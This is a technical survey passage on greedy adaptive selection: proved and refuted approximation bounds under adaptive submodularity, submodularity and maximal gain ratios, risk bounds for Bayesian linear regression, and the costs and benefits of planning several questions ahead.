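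Their proof uses the probability that a policy is still unfinished at each unit of cost. Summing these probabilities gives the policy's average cost. For the eight illnesses, generalized binary search (GBS) is certain to be unfinished during its first two questions, and is unfinished with probability 0.5 during the third and 0.25 during the fourth. Its average is therefore 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.75 questions.

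Let *a*(*t*) be the probability that greedy selection is unfinished at total cost *t*, and *o*(*t*) the same probability for the best policy. The proof scores each greedy question by its expected gain per unit of cost, divided by the value still missing, and bounds the expected scores from above and below.

- Over a complete run, the scores add up to at most *L* = 1 + ln(*Q*/η), because the gap can't fall below η without closing. Only runs that are unfinished at *t* collect any score afterwards, so the expected total after *t* is at most *L* · *a*(*t*).
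- With probability at least *a*(*t*) − *o*(*s*), greedy selection is unfinished at *t* although the best policy would have finished within a cost of *s*. In those cases the best policy closes the whole gap for at most *s*, so by adaptive submodularity the expected greedy score at *t* is at least (*a*(*t*) − *o*(*s*))/*s*.

Al-Thani and colleagues set *s* = *t*/(2*L*) and sum the inequalities over all *t*. This gives *G* ≥ 2*G* − 4*LB*, and therefore *G* ≤ 4*LB*, where *G* is the average cost of greedy selection and *B* is that of the best policy. Using *t*/(β*L*) instead of *t*/(2*L*) would replace the constant 4 with β²/(β − 1), which is smallest at β = 2.

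The same argument also shows that the unchanged greedy rule has an average squared cost at most 27(1 + ln(*Q*/η))² times the lowest possible. This bound matters to anyone who wants to avoid rare but very long runs. A policy with a cost of 1 in 999 of 1,000 runs and a cost of 1,000 in the other has an average cost of about 2, but an average squared cost of about 1,001. A policy with a cost of 10 in every run has a higher average cost, but an average squared cost of only 100.

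For the threshold among 1,024 positions, the formulas allow these average numbers of questions:

| Bound | Average allowed | Status of the general bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of 2011 | 79 | false |
| Golovin and Krause, 2017 | 629 | false |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | 153 | proved |
| Al-Thani and colleagues | 317 | proved |

The 2019 bound is smaller here than the 2022 bound, even though it depends on the number of questions, *n*. This is common when costs are equal, because the 2022 bound multiplies its whole logarithm by 4, whereas *n* only adds ln *n* to the logarithm in the 2019 bound. The 2022 bound is smaller when costs vary widely, when *n* is very large, or when *Q*/η is small.

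Greedy selection usually does far better than any of these bounds. Al-Thani and colleagues tested it on five versions of the data on toxic chemicals and their symptoms, with about 400 chemicals each. The average number of questions was within 0.03% of a lower bound for any policy. When they kept only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, it was within 4%. The theorem's factor for 400 equally likely hypotheses is about 28.

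### A counterexample with four messages

Harris and Nagarajan's counterexample has four items and a target of *Q* = 1. Suppose someone needs a reply from any one of four people, each independently asleep with probability *p* = 0.7221. Message *a* goes to persons 1 and 2, message *b* to persons 3 and 4, and message *c* to persons 1 and 3. Each message costs 1 and brings a reply if at least one recipient is awake. A courier, *d*, always brings a reply but costs 1/(1 − *p*), or about 3.6.

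This objective is adaptive submodular because a failed message never raises the chance that another will succeed, and once a reply arrives, further messages add nothing. The table shows the chance of a reply per unit of cost, which greedy selection maximises.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.278 |
| After *c* fails | 0.278 | 0.278 | – | 0.278 |
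| After *c* and *a* fail | – | 0.278 | – | 0.278 |

Ties allow greedy selection to use the order *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*, and slightly different costs would force it to. The best order is *a*, *b*, *d*. Starting with *c* is a mistake because it reaches one recipient of *a* and one of *b*, so reaching all four people then takes three messages instead of two.

In the best order, the sender needs *b* if persons 1 and 2 are asleep, and the courier if all four are. The average cost is

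1 + *p*² + *p*⁴/(1 − *p*) = 1 + 0.521 + 0.978 = 2.50.

In the greedy order, the sender needs *a* if persons 1 and 3 are asleep, *b* if person 2 is asleep as well, and the courier if all four are. This adds one term:

1 + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴/(1 − *p*) = 1 + 0.521 + 0.377 + 0.978 = 2.88.

The greedy order costs 1.15 times as much. Since *Q* and η are both 1, the logarithm is zero, so the original factor and its square both equal 1. Either bound would imply that the greedy order is optimal here, so the example refutes both.

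The example also satisfies the extra conditions of 2017, so the second proof must also contain an error. One faulty step is the assumption, for self-certifying problems, that a positive expected gain is always at least η. Here η is 1, but after *c* fails the expected gain of *a* is only 0.278. Only a gain that the questioner has received must be at least 1. The example does not contradict the weaker factor that includes δ. The least likely pattern of outcomes has probability 0.04, so even without the square that factor is 4.2.

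Harris and Nagarajan used a computer search to find a larger example of the same type, with a ratio of 1.3. The best constant in front of 1 + ln(*Q*/η) therefore lies between 1.3 and 4, and no later result seems to have narrowed the gap. The lower limit comes from problems with *Q* = 1, where a small additive term could account for all of the excess over 1 + ln(*Q*/η). A bound such as 2 + ln(*Q*/η) would be consistent with both examples, and for large *Q* it would be much better than four times the logarithm.

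Al-Thani and colleagues' proof can't yield a smaller constant without a new idea that distinguishes one target from several. The proof works equally well for the total time to reach several targets, a problem that includes the covering problem for which Feige, Lovász and Tetali ruled out any efficient method with a factor below 4.

### Independent outcomes

Greedy selection is not optimal in the example because the messages overlap. It would have been optimal if *a*, *b* and *c* had gone to six different people. In 2021 Hellerstein, Kletenik and Parthasarathy proved that, for independent outcomes and whole-number values, the factor is 1 + ln *Q*, as originally claimed. No efficient method can improve on the leading term of this factor unless P = NP.

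An earlier result for independent outcomes replaces the total *Q* with the largest value *m* of any single item. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013) proves a factor of 2(1 + ln *m*) for items with two possible outcomes, and *k*(1 + ln *m*) for items with *k* outcomes. With two outcomes and a target of 1,000, the factor is 6.6 if no item is worth more than 10, and 15.8 if one item can be worth 1,000. The formula with *Q* gives 7.9 in both cases.

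These theorems apply to sensors that fail independently, but not to diagnosis or active learning, where the answers depend on a shared hidden fact. The constant for those problems remains uncertain.

### Old and new factors for EC²

Several guarantees took their constants from the 2011 theorem, including the one for equivalence-class edge cutting (EC²). Golovin and colleagues published a factor of 2 ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ) + 1 for it. To replace this factor with a proved one, it is enough to check the conditions of the 2022 theorem:

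- The answers alone determine which hypotheses are ruled out, and therefore which edges are cut.
- A cut edge stays cut, so further answers never lower the value.
- Asking every question leaves hypotheses from only one class, so it always cuts all the edges.
- The weight of the cut edges is adaptive submodular, as Golovin and colleagues proved separately.

As in the published bound, *Q*/η is at most 1/*p*ₘᵢₙ², so the factor is 4(1 + 2 ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ)), exactly four times the published one.

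| Factor for EC² | Value for *p*ₘᵢₙ = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|
| Published in 2010: 2 ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ) + 1 | 14.8 |
| Squared version of 2017 | 220 |
| From the 2022 theorem: 4(1 + 2 ln(1/*p*ₘᵢₙ)) | 59.3 |

If the best policy averages ten questions, the guaranteed upper bound on EC²'s average rises from 148 to 593. Nobody has shown that EC² ever exceeds the published factor. The four-message example shows only that the general theorem can't prove that factor for EC².

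Hyperedge cutting and DiRECt, the methods for overlapping decisions, also measure value by the answers alone, so their factors quadruple too. For the robot pressing a microwave button, the factor rises from about 54 to 217. For the company that gives away samples and sees every adoption they cause, the 2022 theorem gives the first proven factor of order ln *Q*. The factor is about 32 for a target of 1,000 customers.

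The 2022 theorem doesn't cover GBS with unequal priors. A complete diagnosis eliminates every hypothesis but the true one, so the final value is 0.1 if the true hypothesis had a prior of 0.9, and 0.9 if it had a prior of 0.1. Adding the true hypothesis's probability makes the target always 1, but then the value depends on something the questioner doesn't yet know. The logarithmic bounds for GBS still hold because Dasgupta proved them directly, as did Guillory and Bilmes. With *n* equal priors, the final value is the same whichever hypothesis is true, and the theorem gives 4(1 + ln(*n* − 1)), which is almost 4 more than 4 ln *n* and about 32 for 1,000 hypotheses.

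### The worst case

Golovin and Krause's bound on the worst-case cost was never in doubt, because it follows from the fixed-budget guarantee. Under this bound, the worst-case cost of greedy selection is at most ln(*Q*/(δη)) + 1 times the lowest worst-case cost of any policy, where *Q* is now the expected full value. Ordinary adaptive monotonicity and adaptive submodularity are sufficient for the bound.

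Let *k* be the best possible worst-case cost. By the fixed-budget guarantee, greedy selection's expected shortfall is below δη once its cost reaches *k* ln(*Q*/(δη)). If any hidden state were still unfinished, it would have a probability of at least δ and a shortfall of at least η, so the expected shortfall would be at least δη. Every run must therefore be finished by that point, though its last question may take the cost past this amount by at most *k*. For the threshold among 1,024 positions, this means greedy selection never needs more than 149 of the 1,023 questions.

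The prior affects this bound only through δ and the choice of questions. Golovin and Krause therefore suggest that someone who cares about the worst case and has no strong prior should use a prior that is as even as possible while keeping the objective adaptive submodular. In the example of the eight illnesses, GBS with the original prior can take four questions. With equal priors, it starts with fever, rash or cough, then splits the remaining illnesses evenly at each step, and never takes more than three questions.

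Golovin and Krause left open whether the bound for greedy selection needs δ in self-certifying problems. The example of the four messages shows that it does. Sending the courier at once never costs more than 3.6, while the greedy order can cost 6.6. Without δ, the bound's factor would be 1, so the greedy order could not cost more than 3.6 either. If slightly cheaper messages to more people were added, each person as likely to be asleep, greedy selection would try them all before the courier, so its worst-case cost could be arbitrarily many times the lowest possible.

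## Objectives that are only nearly submodular, from 2019

Most guarantees for greedy selection with correlated answers require adaptive submodularity, which a single answer violates if it raises another question's expected gain. Even a slight violation makes these guarantees inapplicable. Researchers have therefore tried to quantify the violation, so that the guarantee can weaken gradually as the violation grows.

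### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced a number that measures how close an objective is to submodular when the set is chosen in advance. They wanted to explain why forward regression works so well. This method, common in medicine and the social sciences, chooses a few variables to predict a quantity, at each step adding the one that most increases R², the share of the variance explained.

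R² isn't submodular, because two variables can explain more variance together than the sum of what they explain separately. Suppose gauge 1 shows 0.6 times an unknown quantity plus 0.8 times some noise, where the quantity and the noise are independent and both have variance 1. Gauge 2 shows only the noise. Gauge 1 alone explains 36% of the quantity's variance and gauge 2 alone explains none, but together they explain all of it, because subtracting 0.8 times gauge 2's reading from gauge 1's removes the noise.

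The submodularity ratio γ compares separate gains with joint gains. For a set *A* already chosen and a group *S* of at most *k* further elements, it is the smallest possible value of

Σ [*f*(*A* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*A*)] / [*f*(*A* ∪ *S*) − *f*(*A*)],

where the sum runs over the elements *x* of *S*. A monotone function is submodular exactly when γ is 1 for all sets. For the two gauges, γ is 0.36.

The 1978 proof for sets still works with one change, which is that the separate gains of the best *k* elements sum to at least γ times the remaining gap to the best value, instead of the whole gap. The greedy choice therefore closes at least γ/*k* of the gap. After *k* steps, at most (1 − γ/*k*)ᵏ ≤ *e*^(−γ) of the gap remains, so greedy selection achieves at least 1 − *e*^(−γ) of the best value. This is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and less than 10% for γ = 0.1. With γ = 0.5, choosing 2*k* elements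 raises the guarantee to 63% of the best value for *k* elements.

*Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm that only evaluates the function can guarantee more than 1 − *e*^(−γ). *Approximate Submodularity and its Applications* (Das and Kempe, 2018) shows that, for a fixed target, greedy selection stays within a factor of essentially order log *n* as long as γ is not close to zero.

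"Nearly submodular" can also mean that every value is within a small percentage of a submodular function's value, but this property is much less useful. Horel and Singer (2016), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, prove that greedy selection of *k* elements achieves almost 63% of the optimal value if the relative error is well below 1/*k*, but may have no constant-factor guarantee if the error is much larger than that. When the total is 100, a 1% error is as large as the gain from an element worth 1, so it can hide which element is best.

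### Why policies have to replace sets

Kusner proposed an adaptive version of the ratio in 2014. It uses expected gains given the answers so far, but still compares separate and joint gains for a fixed set of questions. Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, show that this version isn't enough for a guarantee.

Their counterexample extends the earlier one with the boxes and the note. Suppose there are 100 groups of nine boxes. Every box in one group, chosen uniformly at random, contains 100 dollars, and all other boxes are empty. A note worth 1 dollar identifies the full group. There are also ten coins worth 1.01 dollars each. With ten picks, greedy selection takes the coins, because an unopened box is worth only 1 dollar on average, and ends up with 10.10 dollars. The best policy reads the note, opens the nine full boxes and collects 901 dollars.

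The value of a set is the sum of what its items contain, so for any fixed set, the separate expected gains add up exactly to the joint gain. Kusner's ratio is therefore 1, although greedy selection gets only 1.1% of the best value. The best policy uses the information in the note to choose its next item, and a fixed set can't represent that advantage.

Fujii and Sakaue therefore replace the set with a policy π that asks at most *k* questions. Their adaptive submodularity ratio is the smallest value, over all such policies and all possible earlier answers ψ, of

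Σ P(π asks *e* | ψ) Δ(*e* | ψ) / Δ(π | ψ).

The denominator is the expected gain from following π after receiving ψ. The numerator is the sum of each question's expected gain given ψ alone, weighted by the probability that π asks it. In the example, the best policy always reads the note and opens each of the 900 boxes with probability 1/100, so the numerator is 1 + 9 = 10. The ratio is at most 10/901, or about 0.011, which correctly indicates how badly greedy selection can do.

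If the objective is adaptive monotone, greedy selection of ℓ questions achieves at least a fraction 1 − exp(−γℓ/*k*) of the value of any *k*-question policy. The proof is the same as in 2010, except that the probability-weighted gains add up to at least γ times the best policy's further gain, instead of at least the full gain. The ratio γ is 1 for all policies and answers exactly when the objective is adaptive submodular.

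### Advertisements and sensors

Fujii and Sakaue bound the ratio for two applications. In the first, a company places advertisements one at a time and sees which customers each one reaches. Suppose that exactly one of ten advertisements will reach a particular customer, and each is equally likely to do so. After nine fail, the expected gain of the last rises from 0.1 to 1, so the objective isn't adaptive submodular.

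A policy that tries the advertisements in order until one works always reaches the customer. It uses the first with probability 1, the second with probability 0.9, and so on down to 0.1. These probabilities sum to 5.5, and each advertisement has an initial gain of 0.1, so the ratio for this policy is 0.55. Fujii and Sakaue prove that this is the worst case. For *k* picks, the ratio is at least (*k* + 1)/(2*k*), even when the chances that different advertisements reach the same customer are correlated in other ways. This bound is always above 0.5, so greedy selection keeps more than 39% of the best value.

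In 2017, Yong, Gao and Ozay had proposed measuring how much any single gain can rise. Here a gain can rise tenfold, which would lower the guarantee to 10%. The new ratio is better because it weights each gain by the probability that the policy gets that far.

The bound requires that customers don't influence one another. Suppose 10,000 people stand in a chain, and each copies the previous person with probability 0.99 and otherwise follows a separate adviser. A company can win over the first person, see where the chain breaks, and pay the adviser at that point, so it always knows exactly where the next payment will help. The ratio is then at most 3%. Golovin and Krause proved that when influences act independently, the same feedback makes the objective adaptive submodular.

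The second application is an adaptive form of choosing variables for a regression. A learner has noisy sensors and can replace a few of them with accurate ones, seeing each accurate reading before choosing the next sensor to replace. If the readings are independent, the adaptive ratio is at least the smallest ordinary submodularity ratio across all possible outcomes, so Das and Kempe's bounds carry over. This argument doesn't extend to diagnosis, because there all the answers depend on one hidden illness.

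### How hard the ratio is to compute

For a real question-asking problem, computing the adaptive ratio from its definition means checking every possible set of earlier answers and every policy that could follow. The number of answer sets and the number of policies both grow at least exponentially with the number of questions.

The ordinary ratio is also hard to compute, and *Greed is Still Good* (2018) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can always compute it exactly from the function's values. For regression, Das and Kempe bound the ratio from below by the smallest eigenvalue among the covariance matrices of all sets of 2*k* variables, but finding that eigenvalue is NP-hard in general. The bound can also be loose. For the two gauges, it is 0.2, while the ratio is 0.36. In Das and Kempe's experiments, the ratio was often much larger than the eigenvalue and predicted greedy performance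 better.

Even testing whether a function is submodular can be infeasible. Palit and Yoshida (2026) prove in *Submodularity Is Barely Testable* that distinguishing submodular functions from those that differ from every submodular function on a small fixed share of sets takes at least 2^(√*n*/5) evaluations in the worst case. That is only four evaluations for 100 elements, but about a trillion for 40,000. However, their hardest functions differ from submodular ones by amounts that shrink exponentially with *n*, too little to matter for greedy selection. The result doesn't show that a rough estimate of γ is equally hard to get.

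An upper limit on the ratio is easier to find, because any single policy provides one. If two findings reveal the illness only in combination, each has an information gain of zero by itself, so the ratio for information gain is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) encounters this problem with programs for which observing each feature has a cost. Its guarantee for information gain covers only features of equal cost that the program chooses in advance, and compares them only with other sets of the same size.

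A guarantee requires a lower bound on the adaptive submodularity ratio, and in practice each type of problem needs its own proof of that bound. Fujii and Sakaue's proofs don't cover diagnosis or preference questions.

### The maximal gain ratio

*Adaptive Combinatorial Maximization* (Weitzman and Sabato, 2024) adds the maximal gain ratio β, which describes the policy, whereas the submodularity ratio describes the objective. Suppose a policy stops early, as soon as no remaining question has an expected gain above some threshold. Each threshold gives a ratio between the largest gain still available when the policy stops and the smallest gain among the questions it asked. Weitzman and Sabato set the thresholds so that the shortened policy asks one question on average, then two, and so on, and β is the largest of the resulting ratios.

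For the eight illnesses, generalized binary search (GBS) first selects the question about travel, which has a gain of 0.50. The largest gain after that is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.5. If the policy selects two questions, the second has a gain of 0.24 or 0.25, depending on the first answer, and the largest gain left is 0.12. The ratio is again 0.5, so β is 0.5.

A policy that averages ℓ questions and stops at such a threshold achieves at least

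1 − exp(−ℓ/(β*C*/γ + 1))

of the value of any policy that averages *C* questions. With two questions each, the guarantee for the eight illnesses is 63%. With β = 1 it would be 49%.

β is never larger than α, the factor by which a policy's choices can fall short of the best available gain. α is 1 for greedy selection and can't be smaller, but β can be close to zero if gains fall steeply. A policy can also pass over a better question in the middle of a run and still have β = 1, because β considers only what remains when the policy stops.

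When the target is fixed, Weitzman and Sabato's bound on the average number of questions is

(β*C*/γ + 1) ln(*nQ*/η) + 2,

where *n* is the most questions the policy can ask and *C* is the best policy's average. It covers GBS with unequal priors, which Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem doesn't. In the search for a threshold among 1,024 positions, β is 0.5, because each gain is half the previous one. If *n* is 1,023, this lowers the bound from Esfandiari and colleagues' 153 questions to 85. Unlike γ, β depends only on the policy itself, so one can compute it by running the policy for every hypothesis. But anyone who has done this already knows that the policy needs ten questions. β is therefore most useful when one can derive it without simulation, for instance from a proof that gains shrink by a fixed factor.

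### Very small prior probabilities

For GBS, η is the smallest prior probability, so a single very rare hypothesis makes the logarithm large. Golovin and Krause had suggested rounding up the prior, as in the earlier remedy for GBS, with a minimum of 1/*N*² before rescaling, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. Their bound for this modified prior relied on the squared factor that Harris and Nagarajan later refuted. Weitzman and Sabato prove a bound with a single logarithm in three steps:

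- The increases add up to at most 1/*N*, so rescaling divides each probability by at most 1 + 1/*N*. A policy's average under the true prior is therefore at most 1 + 1/*N* times its average under the modified prior. Weitzman and Sabato simplify this factor to 2.
- The best policy's average rises by at most one question, for the same reason as in the earlier remedy.
- Every modified probability is at least 1/(2*N*²), which limits the logarithm to ln(2*N*²*n*).

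If the questioner uses the modified prior, the average number of questions is at most 2(β(*C* + 1) + 1) ln(2*N*²*n*) + 4. This bound doesn't depend on the smallest probability, but its constants are large. For the device with 20 components, the bound with β = 1 is about 110 questions, although only 22 exist. The theorem also bounds only the number of questions, so it doesn't solve the problem of a rare hypothesis that requires an expensive test.

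### Error removed and error left

Even with a good ratio for the error removed, greedy selection may leave far more error than the best plan. Suppose the expected error is 1 at the start, the best plan reduces it to a small amount ε, and greedy selection reduces it to 1/2. Greedy selection has removed at least half as much error as the best plan, but the error it leaves is 1/(2ε) times as large, or 500 times for ε = 0.001.

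*The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (Mussmann, 2026) uses this example to criticise earlier guarantees for Bayesian linear regression. In this model, several unknown quantities have a joint normal prior, and each answer is a weighted sum of them plus normal noise. The risk is the expected squared error of the final estimates. It depends on the questions asked but not on the answers, so a fixed list can do as well as any adaptive policy, and choosing one step at a time is ordinary greedy selection.

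Mussmann analyses the reciprocal of the risk instead of the reduction in risk. Maximising 1/risk leads to the same greedy choices, but the guarantee then applies to the remaining error. In the example above, the reciprocal is 2 for greedy selection and 1/ε for the best plan, so greedy selection achieves only a fraction 2ε of the best value.

The reciprocal isn't submodular, but its submodularity ratio is at least 1/(1 + *h*), where *h* is the maximum initial leverage score among the questions on the list. A question's initial leverage score is the variance of its noise-free answer before any data arrive, divided by the variance of the noise. If the measured quantity has a prior standard deviation of 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the score is 9, and one measurement divides the quantity's variance by 10. Finding *h* takes one short calculation per question, so it is much easier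 to find than γ.

To prove the bound, Mussmann assigns each question a number that depends on the data so far. A group of questions raises 1/risk by at most the sum of their numbers, and a single question raises it by at least its own number divided by 1 plus its current leverage score. Scores only fall as data arrive, so this divisor never exceeds 1 + *h*. By Das and Kempe's theorem, greedy selection then reaches at least 1 − exp(−1/(1 + *h*)) of the best reciprocal. Inverting this shows that

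greedy risk ≤ (*h* + 1.582) × lowest possible risk.

According to Mussmann, this is the first approximation factor for the remaining risk. In a simulation with 1,000 random questions about 20 quantities, *h* was 1, so the risk under greedy selection was guaranteed to be at most 2.58 times the best risk for any number of questions. An earlier bound on the reduction in risk did not usefully limit the remaining risk after about ten questions.

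### A case with four unknown quantities

The dependence on *h* is unavoidable. Mussmann shows this with four independent quantities whose prior variances are 1, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.47, for a total risk of 2.86. The questioner can ask four of eight questions. Four simple questions each measure one quantity with a leverage score of 4, which divides its variance by 5. Four mixed questions each measure a combination of all four quantities with a leverage score of *h*, and differ only in which quantities they add and which they subtract. It takes all four mixed answers to separate the quantities, and together they divide every variance by 1 + *h*.

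Measuring the first quantity by itself lowers the risk by 0.80. A mixed question lowers it by at most 0.71, however large *h* is, so greedy selection starts with the simple question. At each later step a simple question again lowers the risk more, sometimes by a very small margin, so greedy selection asks all four simple questions.

| *h* | Risk after four simple questions | Risk after four mixed questions | Ratio | Mussmann's upper bound |
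|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.572 | 0.260 | 11/5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.028 | 101/5 | 101.6 |

In general the ratio is (1 + *h*)/5, so any bound for greedy selection must grow at least in proportion to *h*. For *h* = 100, greedy selection removes 80% of the risk and the mixed questions remove 99%. Greedy selection achieves 81% of the possible reduction, well above the classical 63%, but leaves 20 times as much risk as the mixed questions.

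Mussmann's discussion mentions logistic regression, the kind of model behind Bradley-Terry comparisons, but the theorem covers only linear regression. In a logistic model the remaining uncertainty depends on the answers, so adaptive policies can do better than fixed lists, and the proof doesn't apply.

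## Planning several questions ahead: benefits and costs

In Mussmann's example with four unknown quantities, greedy selection leaves far more risk than necessary because no mixed question looks best by itself. A questioner who compared whole sequences of questions would avoid this mistake. Planning this way can save many questions in some problems and none in others, and the computation required rises steeply with each question added to the sequence.

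### Preference questions as a planning problem

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, describes the exact problem for a program that must decide on a user's behalf. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of planning for an agent that can't observe the true state directly. Here the true state is the user's utility function, which gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. The utility function never changes, but the program updates its belief about it, a probability distribution *P*, after every answer.

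At each stage the program can ask another question or make its decision and stop. A typical question is whether the user prefers a certain outcome to a gamble between the best and the worst one. If *c*(*q*) is the cost of question *q* and *P*ᵣ is the belief after answer *r*, the value of the best plan from belief *P* is the larger of these two quantities:

- **Decide now:** the highest expected utility of any decision under *P*.
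- **Ask first:** the maximum over *q* of −*c*(*q*) + γ Σ Pr(*r* | *q*, *P*) *V*(*P*ᵣ).

*V* is the value of the best plan, and it appears again in the second line, so the definition is recursive. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A one-step rule replaces *V*(*P*ᵣ) with the value of deciding immediately after the answer. A two-step rule allows one more question before the decision, and so on. The full recursion also determines when to stop asking questions. A doctor using it would find the plan for the two medical tests that the one-step stopping rule missed.

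Boutilier gives an example in which a one-step rule selects no queries. Six outcomes form a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at 0.9 to 1 and the other four at no more than 0.1, and each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the pair the user values highly. There are seven possible decisions. Six of them each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. The seventh always leads to a safe outcome worth 0.7 to 0.8, or 0.75 on average.

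Suppose the program asks whether the user likes outcome 1. A "yes" leaves two possible pairs, and the best decision for the ring is then worth 0.725 on average, which is less than the 0.75 from the safe decision. A "no" leaves four pairs, and the best decision for the ring is then worth 0.50. The program makes the safe decision after either answer, so the question has no value under a one-step rule. By symmetry, the same is true of every other question about the ring.

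After a "yes", a second question identifies the favourite pair, and the program can obtain 0.95. Boutilier's example subtracts 0.02 for each question. Ignoring errors and discounting, a plan of at most two questions gains about 0.04 over the safe decision. A plan that continues until the favourite pair is certain needs 2.67 questions on average and raises the value from 0.75 to about 0.90.

### What a search costs

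The most direct way to plan is to follow every possible sequence of questions and answers to a fixed depth. With 500 yes/no questions, the first step has 500 × 2 = 1,000 possibilities, the second has 499 × 2 and the third has 498 × 2. The times below are based on an assumed speed of a million paths evaluated per second.

| Questions ahead | Paths | Time per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 seconds |
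| 2 | 998,000 | 1 second |
| 3 | 994 million | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 988 billion | 11 days |

The program has to repeat this search after each real answer. It can reduce the work without changing the result by treating reorderings of the same questions and answers as one situation, as dynamic programming does. This leaves only 166 million situations to evaluate at depth three. Keeping only the 20 questions with the highest one-step scores at each stage leaves 64,000 paths, but this shortlist may omit questions whose value appears only later, which are the reason for planning ahead.

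Another approach is to do most of the calculation before the conversation with the user begins. Boutilier's program learned an approximate formula for the value of each type of question by applying the recursion to hundreds of thousands of sample beliefs. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, this took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time, and the two sides of the recursion then differed by about 2.5% on average. For 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, the reported time per update implies a total of about 38 hours. Choosing a question during the conversation took a few hundredths of a second.

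The program sometimes looped or asked nonsensical questions, which Boutilier attributes to the rough approximation. The way the program values questions may also be a cause. When a belief is a mixture of simpler beliefs, the program values a question at the weighted average of its values under each of them. This average is an upper limit, because it assumes the program can follow the best plan for each simpler belief even though it doesn't know which one is true. In the ring example, each favourite pair has an obvious best decision worth 0.95, so even a worthless question would score 0.93 before discounting. The paper shows that the one-step rule fails on the ring but leaves a systematic comparison of the two approaches to a longer version.

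### Questions that are useful only together

The clerk who may flip every binary digit of a file number is a similar case. Asking about the clerk's habit gives no information about the number by itself. Under a two-step rule, asking about the habit and then any digit gives a full bit, while asking about two particular numbers gives about 0.02 bits. Planning one extra step is therefore enough to find the number in 11 questions instead of about 512. Once the questioner knows the habit, each digit gives a bit immediately, as in the proof by Golovin and colleagues, and planning has no further benefit.

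The two-step rule also fails if the example changes slightly. Suppose the clerk has a secret key of ten binary digits and flips each digit of the file number where the key has a 1. Five people each hold a random string of ten binary digits, and the key has a 1 in each position where an odd number of the five strings have a 1. The questioner can ask each person for their string, so five questions reveal the key and ten more reveal the file number.

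Any four strings reveal nothing about the key, and the clerk's digits reveal nothing about the number without the key. A rule that plans up to five questions ahead therefore sees no gain in asking for the strings or the digits. It tests the numbers one by one and needs about 512 questions, when 15 would be enough. Planning six questions ahead would reveal the gain, but would require comparing more than 10¹⁸ sequences of questions. Each additional person with a string adds just one question to the best plan, but the rule must then plan one more question ahead to see the gain, so no fixed depth is enough in every case.

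Someone who understands how the key works can still find the 15-question plan without a search. Golovin and Krause ruled out this kind of shortcut in a proof that problems without adaptive submodularity can be extremely hard for any efficient method. In their construction, a treasure lies in one of many boxes, and only one of many maps is genuine. As with the strings, reading a few digits of a map reveals nothing about where it points. A puzzle identifies the genuine map, and the questioner can read the puzzle one digit at a time.

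Solving the puzzle means calculating the permanent of a large matrix and reducing the result to a short remainder. The permanent is found by taking every way to pick one entry from each row and column, multiplying the entries in each pick, and adding up the products. There is no known efficient way to calculate it. A questioner with unlimited computing power can always find the treasure by reading the puzzle, solving it, reading the right map and opening the right box. An efficient program can do little better than open boxes at random.

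The theorem shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can come within a factor of order *n*^(1−ε) of the best policy's value, where *n* is the number of items and ε is any positive number. The possible loss grows almost in proportion to the number of items. Allowing the algorithm β times as many picks only divides this factor by β. The result assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of increasingly hard classes of problems, doesn't collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists believe this, although it is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

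Golovin and Krause derive similar limits for the cost of reaching a target and for the summed shortfall. The limits hold even when the value of a set is the sum of what its items contain, so the difficulty comes entirely from what the items reveal about one another. However, the theorem concerns the worst instances. Few questionnaires contain a puzzle of this kind, and a two-step search may be enough for a particular problem.

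### When planning ahead gains nothing

At the other extreme, in some problems the best plan always starts with the best single question. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) proved this in *Twenty Questions with Noise* for the search for a hidden point. The questioner chooses any region and asks whether it contains the point, and the answer may be wrong. The aim is to minimize the expected entropy of the point's position after *N* questions.

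Let *u* be the probability that the point lies in the chosen region. If *f*₁ is the distribution of the reported answer when the truth is "yes", and *f*₀ the distribution when it is "no", the question lowers the entropy *H* of the position by an average of

φ(*u*) = *H*(*uf*₁ + (1 − *u*)*f*₀) − *uH*(*f*₁) − (1 − *u*)*H*(*f*₀).

This is the entropy of the answer minus the part due to errors. Its maximum *C* is called the channel capacity in communication theory. The formula depends on the current belief only through *u*, and the questioner can always find a region with the best value of *u*, so every question can gain exactly *C*, whatever the earlier answers were.

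The proof works backwards from the last question. With one question left, the lowest expected entropy is the current entropy minus *C*. With two left, the first can reduce expected entropy by at most *C*, and the second will reduce it by *C* whichever region the questioner chose first. Repeating this argument shows that the lowest expected entropy after *N* questions is the initial entropy minus *NC*, and a questioner who maximises each immediate gain achieves it. Planning ahead doesn't help because no question can make later questions more useful.

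The kind of error determines the best split. The table gives three examples from the paper's general formulas, each with an error rate of 10%.

| Error | Best value of *u* | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|
| Either answer is wrong 10% of the time | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| No answer arrives 10% of the time | 0.50 | 0.90 bits |
| A true "yes" becomes "no" 10% of the time | 0.46 | 0.76 bits |

The result depends on four conditions. The hidden point must have a continuous distribution, so that a region with exactly the right probability always exists. The questioner must be free to choose the region. Errors must be independent from one question to the next and equally likely for every question. Success must be measured by entropy.

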